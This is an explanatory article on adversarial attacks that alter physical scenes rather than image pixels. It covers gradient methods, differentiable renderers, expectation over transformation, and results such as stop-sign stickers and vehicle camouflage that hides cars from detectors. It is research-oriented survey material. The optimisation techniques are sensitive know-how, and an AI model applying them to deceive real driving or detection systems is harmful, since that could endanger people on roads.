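# Adversarial attacks that change the scene instead of the pixels

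## Scenes, sensors and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on a computer vision system is a deliberate change to the system's input, intended to make the system give a wrong answer. One such system is a deep network that names the object in a picture. A deep network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which it acquires by training on examples. An attacker who can edit a stored photograph of a parked car can add noise too faint for a person to notice and make the network call the car something else. The noise is only in that file, so a new photograph of the same car won't contain it. The attacker could instead repaint the car in a pattern chosen to fool the network. The paint would then appear in every later photograph of the car, whoever takes it, though distance, angle and light affect how much of the pattern reaches the camera and whether it still works.

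A pixel attack edits the values of a finished digital image, each pixel independently. A scene attack changes objects, surfaces, light, viewpoint, other agents or the signals that reach a sensor, before the image or scan forms. The difference matters most for machines that move. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues noted in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) that cars, drones and robots use deep networks in their control software. Someone who can't access a car's computer can still alter the road signs that the car depends on.

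### What counts as an adversarial example

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified very slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. The model gets the clean input right and the modified one wrong, and a person can hardly tell the two apart. Scene attacks usually allow changes that people can see. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and shaped them like graffiti, which most people ignore. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of more than 100 studies, accept changes that are "perceptible but not conspicuous". In all of these cases, a person would still name the object correctly.

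Attackers differ in what they know about the network they are attacking, called the victim model. A white-box attacker has its weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output changes as each part of the input changes. A black-box attacker sees only outputs or scores. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a grey-box case, where the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because an attack computed on one model often works on another, an effect known as transfer. Kurakin and colleagues computed adversarial images against the Inception v3 network, printed them, and found that the prints also fooled a phone app running a different model.

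Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong output chosen in advance. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only change the output from one breed of sled dog to another. Making a model read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign is a targeted attack, and a more worrying one. An attack on an object detector, which draws boxes around the things it finds, may aim to stop any box from appearing.

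### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box pixel attack fits in one line. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the weights. $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry per pixel value, which gives how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The computation takes one backward pass through the network. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes the targeted version, in which the attacker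 replaces $y$ with the desired label $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny steps matter by starting from a linear model, which scores an image by multiplying each value by a weight and summing. If $n$ is the number of values and $m$ the average size of a weight, the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no value changes by more than $\epsilon$, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Random noise of the same strength has little effect because its contributions to the score cancel on average. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way, and the attack's success is decent evidence for that. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an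 8-bit image can store, made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, with a much larger step of a quarter of the brightness range, another type of network misread 89.4% of the altered images, which people could still read easily.

Kurakin and colleagues extended the method by taking many small steps and clipping every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value after each step. These iterative attacks produce finer patterns and fool the network more often when it receives the image file directly.

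All of this relies on raising or lowering each pixel's value independently of its neighbours, which only someone who controls the file can do. A person painting a car cannot control pixels individually, because one patch of paint covers many pixels in a close photograph and perhaps two in a distant one.

### From scene to action

A scene attack has a longer path to the network's output than a pixel attack, and *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) expresses that path as a composition of two functions. Let $X$ be the scene parameters, the numbers that describe a scene, such as the corner positions of a surface model, its colours, the pose of an object, the position of a lamp or the layout of a road. A function $r$ turns $X$ into sensor data. In simulation, $r$ is a renderer, a program that draws an image from these parameters. In the real world, it is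 a camera or a LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The network $f$ then returns $f(r(X))$, such as a label or a set of boxes. In a car or a robot, a controller turns that output into braking, steering or arm movement, though in some systems $f$ returns the movement directly. The resulting action changes the scene, and therefore the next $X$.

A pixel attack enters between $r$ and $f$. It adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the finished image, and the network computes

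$$f(r(X) + \delta)$$

A scene attack enters before $r$, and the network computes

$$f(r(X + \Delta X))$$

The image still changes, by $r(X+\Delta X) - r(X)$, but the attacker can change it only through the renderer or the sensor and so cannot choose that difference freely. To find a good $\Delta X$, the attacker has to work backwards through both $r$ and $f$, which Zeng and colleagues found harder than attacking pixels.

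Changing the scene can in principle produce the same picture as changing the pixels, but only for one camera position in one light. Zeng and colleagues point out that a per-pixel attack can count as a per-pixel change of albedo, the share of light that a surface reflects, so an extremely detailed paint job could reproduce it. When the camera moves, however, each speck of paint lands on different pixels, whereas an attacker inside the data stream can compute new noise for every frame.

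In practice, the two kinds of attack require different access. To add $\delta$, an attacker has to change the data between the sensor and the network. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) observe in *MeshAdv* that securing the camera is enough to prevent this, but it doesn't protect against a repainted car. To change the scene, an attacker needs access to the surroundings, such as a few minutes with a road sign or a chance to leave an object by the kerb. This is separate from white-box or black-box access, which concerns knowledge of the model. An attacker who knows all the weights can compute stickers at home and never touch the vehicle. Eykholt and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, on the grounds that someone could reverse-engineer a close copy of the model from a car.

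A wrong value of $f(r(X))$ also does not necessarily lead to a wrong action. In their road test, a car drove towards a stop sign with a camera running, and the classifier labelled the video frames afterwards. No controller used those labels to decide whether to brake.

### Cases near the line

Photographing a printed adversarial image resembles a scene attack because the camera captures a physical object. Kurakin and colleagues were the first to run this test. For each setting, they printed 102 random images with and without adversarial noise on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone in ordinary indoor light, then cropped out each picture and classified it. With the fast gradient sign method at 16 brightness levels out of 255, the network correctly classified 79.8% of the photographed clean prints and 36.4% of the adversarial ones. Its accuracy on the original adversarial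 files was 36.3%, so printing and photographing them barely weakened the attack. Finer noise survived the process much less well. With an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class, accuracy was 1.0% on the files but 60.0% on the photographed prints.

The same experiment shows how much a success rate depends on which images are counted. When the fast method was applied to randomly chosen images, the network misclassified 63.6% of the resulting photographs, including some it would have misclassified without the attack. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images whose digital files had already fooled the network with high confidence, the share rose to 94.9%.

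*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) later repeated the test with an iPhone 13 Pro and perturbations of 2 to 16 levels. This time printing destroyed ordinary digital noise, and the network classified the photographs correctly. Noise optimised on the model's predictions for the photographed prints survived, and in many cases drove accuracy to zero. Whether noise survives printing probably depends a good deal on the printer, camera and network. In both studies the attacker designed a flat image, pixel by pixel, and showed it to the camera more or less straight on. Zeng and colleagues still class this as an attack on pixels, and it seems fairest to call it a printed attack and separate it from changes to the objects themselves.

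A flat sticker on a real sign is a scene attack. Eykholt and colleagues computed theirs from photographs, without a 3D model, but a mask kept the pattern within the face of the sign, and the pattern turned and shrank with the sign from one photograph to the next. A flat object needs no other geometry. The classifier mistook the stop sign for the sign they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the frames from the moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves and gave it cropped signs, so it never had to find a sign in a street. Detectors do have to find the sign, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites work by Lu and colleagues in which detectors of the time were immune to the same stickers. The camera-sticker attack is unusual because it puts a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves every object alone. It is still a scene attack because it changes the light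 before an image forms, although the attacker needs access to the camera.

Simple warping of a photograph cannot predict how a textured 3D object looks from behind. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) therefore optimised the object's surface colours for their average effect over many rendered views, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Xiao and colleagues started with uniformly coloured objects, such as aeroplanes and bicycles, and either recoloured the surface or kept the colour and moved the vertices of the mesh, the net of triangles that describes the shape. Both are scene attacks, because $\Delta X$ consists of surface colours in the first and vertex positions in the second.

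Editing a point cloud changes the sensor's output, $r(X)$, rather than the scene. The two are easy to confuse because a point cloud, the form in which a LiDAR or depth camera delivers its data, is an unordered list of 3D points sampled from surfaces, so shifting a point looks like shifting a piece of the object. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, moved existing points slightly and also added new ones, and the classifier PointNet gave the answer they had chosen in nearly every case. Someone who edits the coordinates in a recorded scan is working on $r(X) + \delta$ and needs access to the data stream, just as with pixels. Xiang and colleagues say in a footnote that it is still a question how to produce scattered extra points near a surface in the real world.

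### Simulated and built attacks

Researchers use "physical" in two different senses. For Zeng and colleagues, the "physical space" is the set of parameters that go into a renderer, so an attack may take place entirely on a computer. Wang and colleagues require two more steps: manufacturing the pattern, then capturing it with a sensor under whatever light, weather and angle are present. Each step loses some of the pattern, and a renderer simulates only the losses its programmer included.

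Athalye and colleagues tested adversarial objects both in simulation and in physical form. In simulation, they made 200 textures for ten 3D models, including a car and a taxi, each texture with a random target class. On average across the textures, the network classified 83.4% of the rendered views as the target class. They then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso, its target class, in 59. Two objects are too few to compare rates, but they show that adversarial objects can exist outside a renderer. Each scene attack from here on is labelled simulated or built, because only built attacks have been tested with a real sensor.

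Published work covers the scene parameters very unevenly. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks that use a differentiable renderer, which also computes how each pixel changes with each scene parameter. The 2025 version of the survey covers 28 works, 24 of them attacks, and counts 15 that change texture, 7 geometry, 5 pose, 2 illumination and 1 the sensor. (The counts add up to 30, so some works appear under more than one heading.) Hull and colleagues attribute texture's lead to history, since the first adversarial work was on 2D images. That seems right, as a texture is itself an image and the older methods need little change. They call light underexplored because researchers lack tools that control it realistically across a whole scene. Their count leaves out attacks found without a differentiable renderer, such as the stop-sign stickers, so it reflects the tools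 researchers have had more than how safe each part of a scene is.

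## How an attacker searches over scene parameters

To find a harmful change $\Delta X$, an attacker usually starts with an ordinary scene and improves on it round by round. In each round, the attacker renders the scene, runs the victim model on the image, computes a loss, and adjusts the scene parameters to lower that loss. The loss here is the attacker's own, and it falls as the model's output approaches the error the attacker wants. (In the fast gradient sign method, the loss measured the model's error, so the attacker raised it.) With $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, one round is

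$$X_{t+1} = X_t - \eta\,\nabla_X L\big(f(r(X_t))\big)$$

Zeng and colleagues used the probability of the correct class as their loss. They stopped when the attack succeeded or after a fixed number of rounds.

In *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) ran the same loop in simulation against the object detector YOLOv2. They put a letter-shaped logo on the clothes of a 3D human model, rendered the model from 21 angles between -10 and 10 degrees, and pasted the renders onto photographs of streets and parks. Their loss was the detector's highest confidence in any box containing a person, plus a penalty for abrupt colour changes within the logo. The search could change only the logo's colours, and in each round they backpropagated the loss through the detector and the renderer to get the gradient for those colours.

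Most of this is standard machine learning. The difficulty is in the gradient $\nabla_X$, which has to pass through the renderer.

### From the loss back to a vertex

Suppose the attacker wants to dent a surface. Let $V$ be the vertex positions of the mesh, $N$ the normals (the directions in which its triangles face) and $I$ the pixel values. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, use the chain rule to split the gradient into three factors:

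$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial N}\,\frac{\partial N}{\partial V}$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial I$ tells the attacker how the loss changes with each pixel, and it comes from one backward pass through the network, just as in a pixel attack. The factor $\partial I/\partial N$ gives the change in a pixel's colour as the surface behind it tilts, and $\partial N/\partial V$ gives the tilt that results from moving a vertex. For a single triangle with unit normal $\mathbf{n}$, let $\mathbf{h}$ be the shortest vector from one edge to the opposite corner $\mathbf{v}$. Then

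$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{n}}{\partial \mathbf{v}} = -\frac{\mathbf{h}\,\mathbf{n}^{\mathsf T}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}$$

(Liu and colleagues omit the minus sign, which the formula needs if $\mathbf{h}$ points towards the corner.) Only movement along the normal tilts the triangle, and the same movement tilts a small triangle more than a large one.

For example, suppose a matt patch has brightness $0.8\cos(a)$, where $a$ is the angle between its normal and the direction of the lamp. At $a = 60$ degrees the brightness is 0.4, and its slope is $-0.8\sin(a)$, or -0.693 per radian. If the patch is a triangle 10 cm high and raising its corner tilts it directly away from the lamp, very small movements increase the angle by 10 radians per metre. If the backward pass gives a loss slope of 2 per unit of brightness, multiplying the three slopes gives $2 \times (-0.693) \times 10 = -13.9$ per metre, so raising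 the corner by one millimetre lowers the loss by about 0.014. Backpropagation computes these slopes for every vertex of a mesh at once, which is why attackers want a renderer that supports it.

This calculation assumes that the pixel goes on showing the same triangle. A renderer first picks the triangle nearest to the camera among those covering a pixel, then works out the colour. The first step produces a triangle's identification number, which can't change by a small amount. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a scene of one white triangle and two black ones. A pixel inside the white triangle has brightness 1 and stays that bright when any corner moves slightly, so its gradient is zero. But once a corner has moved far enough, the white triangle no longer covers the pixel, which turns black. Ordinary renderers are therefore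 formally differentiable almost everywhere, as *GenDR* (2022) acknowledges, but their gradients aren't necessarily useful.

Taking more samples per pixel does not correct the derivatives that naive automatic differentiation gives at an object's edge. Suppose a white surface covers the left part of a black pixel of width 1, up to position $s$. The pixel's true brightness is $s$, so its derivative with respect to $s$ is 1. But each sample point is either white or black, so software that differentiates the colour at each point gets zero every time, and the average is also zero. The same error occurs wherever one part of an object hides another. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs* that naive automatic differentiation gives derivatives too biased to use for geometry. An attacker who relies on it can learn how to change a surface's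 shading but gets no information about its outline.

### Gradients from mesh renderers

One remedy is to render the image as usual but use an approximate gradient. *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) calculates the distance $\delta x$ that a corner would have to move for its triangle to reach a given pixel. If the pixel would then change by $\delta I$, the method uses $\delta I/\delta x$ as the gradient. For a white triangle whose corner would have to move four pixels to reach a black pixel, this gives 1/4. The true gradient is zero because a tiny movement doesn't change the pixel, but the optimiser can use the approximation to choose which way to move the corner. The method applies it only where the movement would change the loss in the right direction.

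This renderer, usually called the Neural Mesh Renderer, lets an attacker vary vertices, textures, the camera and simple lights. Both the logo attack and MeshAdv used it. According to *Soft Rasterizer* (2019), it cannot pass gradients to triangles hidden behind others or optimise a triangle's depth. *Soft Rasterizer* removes both limits by changing the image itself. Every triangle contributes to every pixel with a weight that depends on its distance from the pixel and from the camera, so a hidden triangle still has some influence. This blurs the picture, and an attack that works on blurred edges may fail on the sharp ones that a camera records.

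Other renderers treat the edges separately. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) smooths only the pixels along visible boundaries, though it misses some silhouette edges. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) simulates light paths realistically and takes extra samples along the edges to measure how the covered area changes. An attacker could use this method to vary the camera, shape, material and lighting in one search, but it requires a lot of computation. *Differentiable Surface Rendering via Non-Differentiable Sampling* (2021) notes that the computation such methods need grows with the number of edges in the mesh, and the survey by Kato and colleagues lists slow rendering and noisy gradients as their main drawbacks. *Rasterized Edge Gradients* (Pidhorskyi, Simon and colleagues, 2024) obtains edge gradients from an ordinary rasterised image without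 altering it. This is useful for attacks because the victim model receives the image the renderer actually produces.

Liu and colleagues ignore the edge problem. They argue that an infinitesimal change doesn't alter which surfaces are visible, and they differentiate the shading formula exactly. To do this, they assume matt surfaces, distant lights and light that bounces only once, from the lamp to the surface to the camera, so there are no shadows. These assumptions make the search fast, and an attack normally needs fewer than ten rounds, which take a few seconds. The renderer can handle more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR, an earlier differentiable renderer, ran out of memory above 3,500. Liu and colleagues fooled classifiers in simulation by changing the lighting and by making small dents. They could not use the renderer to make a surface glossier or to search for a new pose, and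 they left both to future work.

Exact gradients are much easier to get for colour than for shape. Athalye and colleagues noticed that once the pose and the light are fixed, each pixel in a simple render is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The whole image is $Mx + b$, where $x$ is the texture, $M$ a matrix of weights and $b$ the background. The gradient with respect to the texture is $M^{\mathsf T}$ times the gradient with respect to the pixels. A slightly modified ordinary renderer can supply $M$ and $b$, and edges cause no trouble because they stay in place when only the texture changes. This simplicity is probably one reason texture attacks lead all others in the published work.

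### Learned renderers, radiance fields and splats

An attacker can train a neural network, which is already differentiable, to imitate a renderer instead of making the renderer itself differentiable. Zeng and colleagues used a network that turns surface normals, material and a map of the incoming light into an image. The attacker can vary only the network's inputs, which in this case did not include the camera's position. Liu and colleagues object that such a network is biased towards the style of its training images, and that its gradients are inaccurate wherever it learned imperfectly. The attacker may then exploit an error in the network's images that would not occur in a real scene.

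A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network trained on photographs of one object or place. It returns a colour and a density for any point in space, and a renderer adds these up along each pixel's line of sight. With a NeRF, the attacker needs no hand-made 3D model and can vary the viewpoint, as the attack ViewFool does, or the object itself. Hull and colleagues describe TT3D, which optimises an object through a NeRF and converts it into a mesh, but scales poorly because the optimisation is slow. Light is harder to vary because a standard NeRF stores colours as they looked in the original photographs, with the sunlight and shadows of that day mixed in.

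Since 2025 several attacks have used 3D Gaussian splatting, which also builds a scene from photographs but renders it much faster. The scene is a large set of soft blobs. A blob centred at $\mu$ has the profile

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{x}-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\mu)\big)$$

where $\Sigma$ sets its size, stretch and orientation. Each blob also has an opacity and a colour, and the colour can depend on the direction of view. To make an image, the renderer projects the blobs onto the picture and blends them. Because every blob fades out gradually, moving one changes the nearby pixels smoothly, and the attacker gets gradients for shape as well as colour.

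*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents two simulated attacks of this kind. DAGGER changes the blobs directly by gradient steps to deceive detectors such as Faster R-CNN. CLOAK hides adversarial textures in the view-dependent colours, so that a car looks normal from most directions and adversarial from a few. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) also uses view-dependent colours but needs no access to the victim's weights or design. The attacker fine-tunes a publicly available splat scene, and the altered scene fooled several detectors, including versions of YOLO and DETR. *ComplicitSplat* also describes MPAM-3DGS, an attack that perturbs the blobs' positions, sizes, rotations, colours and opacities and often leaves jagged boundaries that reveal it. All of these attacks edit a stored 3D scene. They threaten systems trained or tested on such scenes, but most of the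 results could not be painted onto a real car.

A pattern meant to be painted on a real car can't use view-dependent colour. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the optimiser in the team's earlier splatting attack, PGA (2025), gave the car one pattern from the left and a different one from the right, which no single coat of paint can do. *R-PGA* instead gives each blob an albedo, a roughness, a metallic value and a normal, and computes the colour from these and a separate map of the surrounding light. The search changes only the albedo, while the light can vary from round to round. The blobs represent only the car, because separating light from material across a whole outdoor scene made the reconstruction collapse. A trained image-translation model adjusts the background to match the new light.

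Lou and colleagues optimised their camouflage against the detector YOLO-v3 and tested it on images from the driving simulator CARLA. They measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses cars or raises false alarms. The new camouflage reduced YOLO-v3's score from 52.5% on the plain car to 2.3%, while PGA reduced it to 3.2%. The advantage over PGA was larger when the camouflage was transferred to other detectors. Averaged over YOLO-v3 and five others, the score was above 60% without camouflage, about 16% with PGA and about 7% with the new version. Larger general-purpose vision models were much less affected, with DINO still scoring 74% and GLIP 67%. Lou and colleagues also tested the attack physically with printed stickers on a 1:24 model car, where it beat the best competing camouflage by about 6 points.

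### Searching without gradients

Many of the most realistic renderers and simulators offer no gradients at all. The attacker can still estimate a slope by moving one parameter a little in each direction and comparing the losses. For parameter number $d$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_d} \approx \frac{L\big(f(r(X+\delta e_d))\big) - L\big(f(r(X-\delta e_d))\big)}{2\delta}$$

where $e_d$ is a vector with a 1 in position $d$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\delta$ is a small step. This is a central difference. It treats the renderer and the victim model as one sealed unit, so it also works for a black-box attacker who sees only the model's scores.

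For the patch with brightness $0.8\cos(a)$, rendering at 60 degrees plus and minus $\delta = 0.01$ radians gives 0.39305 and 0.40691. Dividing their difference by 0.02 gives -0.693, which matches the exact slope. The step must not be too small, because rounding can distort the estimate. A renderer that saves 8-bit images rounds these two values to levels 100 and 104 out of 255, which changes the estimate to -0.784. With $\delta = 0.0001$, both renders round to level 102 and the estimated slope is zero. In a real image many pixels change together, so some of the rounding errors cancel. Large steps also help at edges, because an outline that moves across a pixel's centre changes the image, and the central difference includes that change.

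The main drawback of central differences is that every parameter needs two renders. Zeng and colleagues used the open-source program Blender to search over 14 parameters: five for the light, and three each for the object's colour, position and rotation. Each step with a full gradient takes 28 renders and 28 runs of the victim model. A mesh with 10,000 vertices has 30,000 coordinates, so one step would take 60,000 renders. Zeng and colleagues could save time by updating only a random subset of the parameters in each step, though they would then need more steps. Central differences therefore suit attacks on a few powerful parameters, such as the position of a lamp, but are impractical for a detailed texture or shape.

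A random search uses no gradients. The attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if the loss falls. An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, discards those with the highest loss, and mixes and slightly alters the survivors to make the next generation. Lou and colleagues mention an early camouflage attack on vehicles that used a genetic algorithm, which is a type of evolutionary search, because the renderer could not be differentiated. Both methods can handle choices that have no gradient, such as which of ten car models to park at a junction. Some attacks on driving agents extend this by learning a distribution of scenes that cause failures. However, most random changes achieve little. Liu and colleagues found that gradient-based changes to light and shape fooled the classifier more often than random changes of the same maximum size.

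### Averaging over views

A search that uses a single camera position finds a change that works from that position. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many views instead, and Athalye and colleagues write its objective as

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original texture and $x'$ the altered one. Each $t$ renders the object with a pose, distance, lighting and background drawn at random from a distribution $T$. $P(y_t \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class $y_t$. $d$ is the distance between the two rendered images in a colour space designed to match human perception, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attacker penalises visible changes. In attacks that don't alter texture, $x$ can stand for any other scene parameters.

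An attacker cannot compute the average over infinitely many views exactly, so Athalye and colleagues estimated it from 40 renders per step, reusing up to 80% of them from the previous step because new poses were slow to prepare. For their 3D-printed objects, they also varied the brightness by a factor of 0.5 to 2 and each colour channel by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, to allow for lighting and for errors in the printer's colours. Without gradients, expectation over transformation (EOT) soon becomes impractical, because 40 views of a 14-parameter scene need 1,120 renders per step, two for each parameter in each view.

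Averaging over many views makes an attack more reliable because it removes details that work only from certain angles. A speck of paint that helps the attack from one angle may hurt it from the next, so its effects tend to cancel. A broad stripe or patch that helps from most angles keeps its effect, and the optimiser strengthens it.

In simulated attacks by Liu and colleagues, optimising against more camera views made the attack succeed more often on unseen views. They added up the gradients from each camera, then tested the result on views left out of the search. Lighting optimised for one view succeeded on 29.4% of unseen views, and lighting optimised for five succeeded on 64.2%. For changes of shape, the figures were only 0.6% and 3.6%. Shape attacks probably need many more views because a dent on one side of an object may be invisible from the other, while a new lamp affects every side.

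An adversarial example that must work under a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger change. Athalye and colleagues report that an example that only has to survive rotation by up to 30 degrees needs less alteration than one that must also survive shifting and resizing. Their flat images, which had to withstand small rotations, scaling and noise, changed by an average of $5.6\times10^{-5}$ per pixel in a perceptual colour measure. Their 3D objects, which had to work from every side, changed by $5.9\times10^{-3}$, about a hundred times as much. Not all of that gap comes from the wider range of views, because the objects also differed from the images in other ways. If the range is too wide for the permitted change, no solution exists. EOT also gives no guarantee for conditions outside $T$, so an attacker who never rendered fog cannot count on the attack working in fog.

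An attack can do well on average over $T$ and still always fail from some views. Lou and colleagues mapped the failures of three EOT-based camouflages by camera angle and found that all three failed in similar regions. They attribute this to the shape of the car and to parts without camouflage, such as windows. Easy views dominate the average early in the search, and the search converges before the attack works from the hard ones.

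Their remedy is to render hard views more often. They divide the conditions into bins and keep a running score $s_i$ of the attacker's loss in each bin. They then choose bin $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the choice favours hard bins. With two bins scoring 0.1 and 0.9 and $\tau = 1$, the harder one gets 69% of the renders instead of half. Lou and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst loss, though strictly that requires the scores to equal the current losses, and a running average lags behind them. Their full search took 20,000 steps of eight renders each, or 160,000 renders. Central differences on a mesh of 10,000 vertices would use up that many in fewer than three steps.

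## Why changing a scene is harder than changing pixels

Changing a scene can alter an image in fewer ways than editing its pixels can, so an attacker with exact gradients and plenty of computing power can still fail. Zeng and colleagues measured the difference by attacking the same networks both ways, in work posted in 2017 and published in 2019 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

### The same networks attacked both ways

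The experiment used 55 categories of rigid objects from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models. Zeng and colleagues took two ImageNet classifiers, the 8-layer AlexNet and the 34-layer ResNet-34, and trained them further on renders of 125 objects per category, each seen from four fixed viewpoints. AlexNet classified 73.59% of the test renders correctly, and ResNet-34 classified 79.35% correctly. For each category, the researchers chose the five images that ResNet-34 classified correctly with the most confidence, then dropped any that AlexNet got wrong, which left 233 images to attack. Confident answers are probably harder to overturn, so average images might have been easier to attack.

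They first used their learned renderer, whose inputs are surface normals, material and incoming light. They attacked the pixels, then each of these three groups of scene parameters separately, then all three together. Every attack was white-box and untargeted, and repeated the fast gradient sign method for up to 120 rounds. If a pixel changed by more than 18 brightness levels from its original value, they cut the change back to 18. Few pixels needed this. In the surface-normal attacks on ResNet-34, for example, the limit affected an average of 6.3 pixels per 448-by-448 image.

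To compare the sizes of the changes, they measured all of them on the rendered image:

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{w,h}\|\Delta\mathbf{y}_{w,h}\|^2}$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height, and $\Delta\mathbf{y}_{w,h}$ is the change in one pixel's red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the three colours, a $p$ of 0.0051 means each colour changes by about three quarters of one brightness level out of 255, and a $p$ of 0.0552 means about eight levels. The table gives $p$ in thousandths. Its last two columns come from a second task, in which a network answers questions about a picture.

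| What the attacker changed | ResNet-34 success | $p$ | AlexNet success | $p$ | Question-answering success | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.57% | 5.1 | 100.00% | 5.7 | 96.33% | 2.1 |
| Surface normals | 88.41% | 9.3 | 89.27% | 10.8 | 83.67% | 6.8 |
| Illumination | 14.16% | 29.3 | 29.61% | 25.8 | 48.67% | 9.5 |
| Material | 3.43% | 55.2 | 18.88% | 25.8 | 8.33% | 12.3 |
| All three scene groups | 94.85% | 16.4 | 94.42% | 18.1 | 90.67% | 8.8 |

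Against ResNet-34, the pixel attack failed on one image out of 233, while material changes succeeded on only eight and were more than ten times as large. The high success rate for surface normals calls for some caution, because the normals formed a grid as large as the image, with two angles for each pixel, and the attack could change each entry separately. The altered normals did not have to form a surface that someone could build. The normals attack is therefore the closest of the three to a pixel attack, and the combined attack includes it.

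Zeng and colleagues then repeated the comparison in Blender, using central differences over 14 parameters of light, colour and pose. They attacked 102 images, the two most confidently classified from each of 51 categories. Pixel attacks fooled AlexNet on 99 of them within 500 steps and ResNet-34 on all 102 within 200 steps. Within the same step limits, scene attacks fooled AlexNet on 14 images and ResNet-34 on 6.

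Part of that gap may come from the search. The researchers estimated each slope with a step of only 0.0001, and rounding could hide the effect of such a small step if the renders were 8-bit images. They also say that a more powerful optimiser could find more adversarial scenes. The 14 and 6 are minimums, because a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful scene exists.

For the question-answering task, Zeng and colleagues used CLEVR, a generator of scenes with simple coloured solids and questions about them. The victim model turns each question into a small program and runs it on the image. Its errors were sometimes absurd, and it once answered "no" when asked for the shape of an object. In Blender, scene attacks succeeded on 22 of 100 targets within 500 steps, while pixel attacks succeeded on 66 within 500 steps and 93 within 1,200. Many of the successful scene attacks mainly changed the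 colour of the object that the question was about. Enough recolouring would change the correct answer too, but the researchers inspected the images and report that their penalty on visible changes prevented this.

### One parameter moves many pixels

Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to rendering, which makes pixels change together. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of four equally lit pixels, with weights 3, -2, 1 and -1, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.05. A pixel attack raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others, which shifts the score by $0.05\times(3+2+1+1)=0.35$. A lamp that lights all four pixels equally can only raise or lower them together, so it shifts the score by at most $0.05\times(3-2+1-1)=0.05$, a seventh as much.

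The disadvantage grows with the size of the image. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, a pixel attack shifts the score by $\epsilon mn$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. If the signs of the weights are random, the effects of a uniform brightening mostly cancel, and it typically shifts the score by about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the pixel attack's shift is about 388 times as large. Real networks also respond to broad patterns such as shading, so the true ratio should be smaller.

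A small scene change $\Delta X$ alters the image by approximately $J\,\Delta X$. Each column of the matrix $J$ describes how every pixel responds to one scene parameter, and the attacker can make only image changes that combine these columns. In the four-pixel example, suppose one lamp lights the first and third pixels and another lights the second and fourth. Brightening one and dimming the other gives the full shift of 0.35. If instead one lamp lights the first two pixels and the other lights the last two, the best shift is still 0.05. A second lamp helps only if it separates the pixels the attacker wants to brighten from those the attacker wants to darken.

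This explains the order of the results better than the number of parameters does. A surface normal affects roughly one pixel, so nearly all the other entries in its column of $J$ are zero. The map of incoming light also has many entries, but each one lights a large part of the object.

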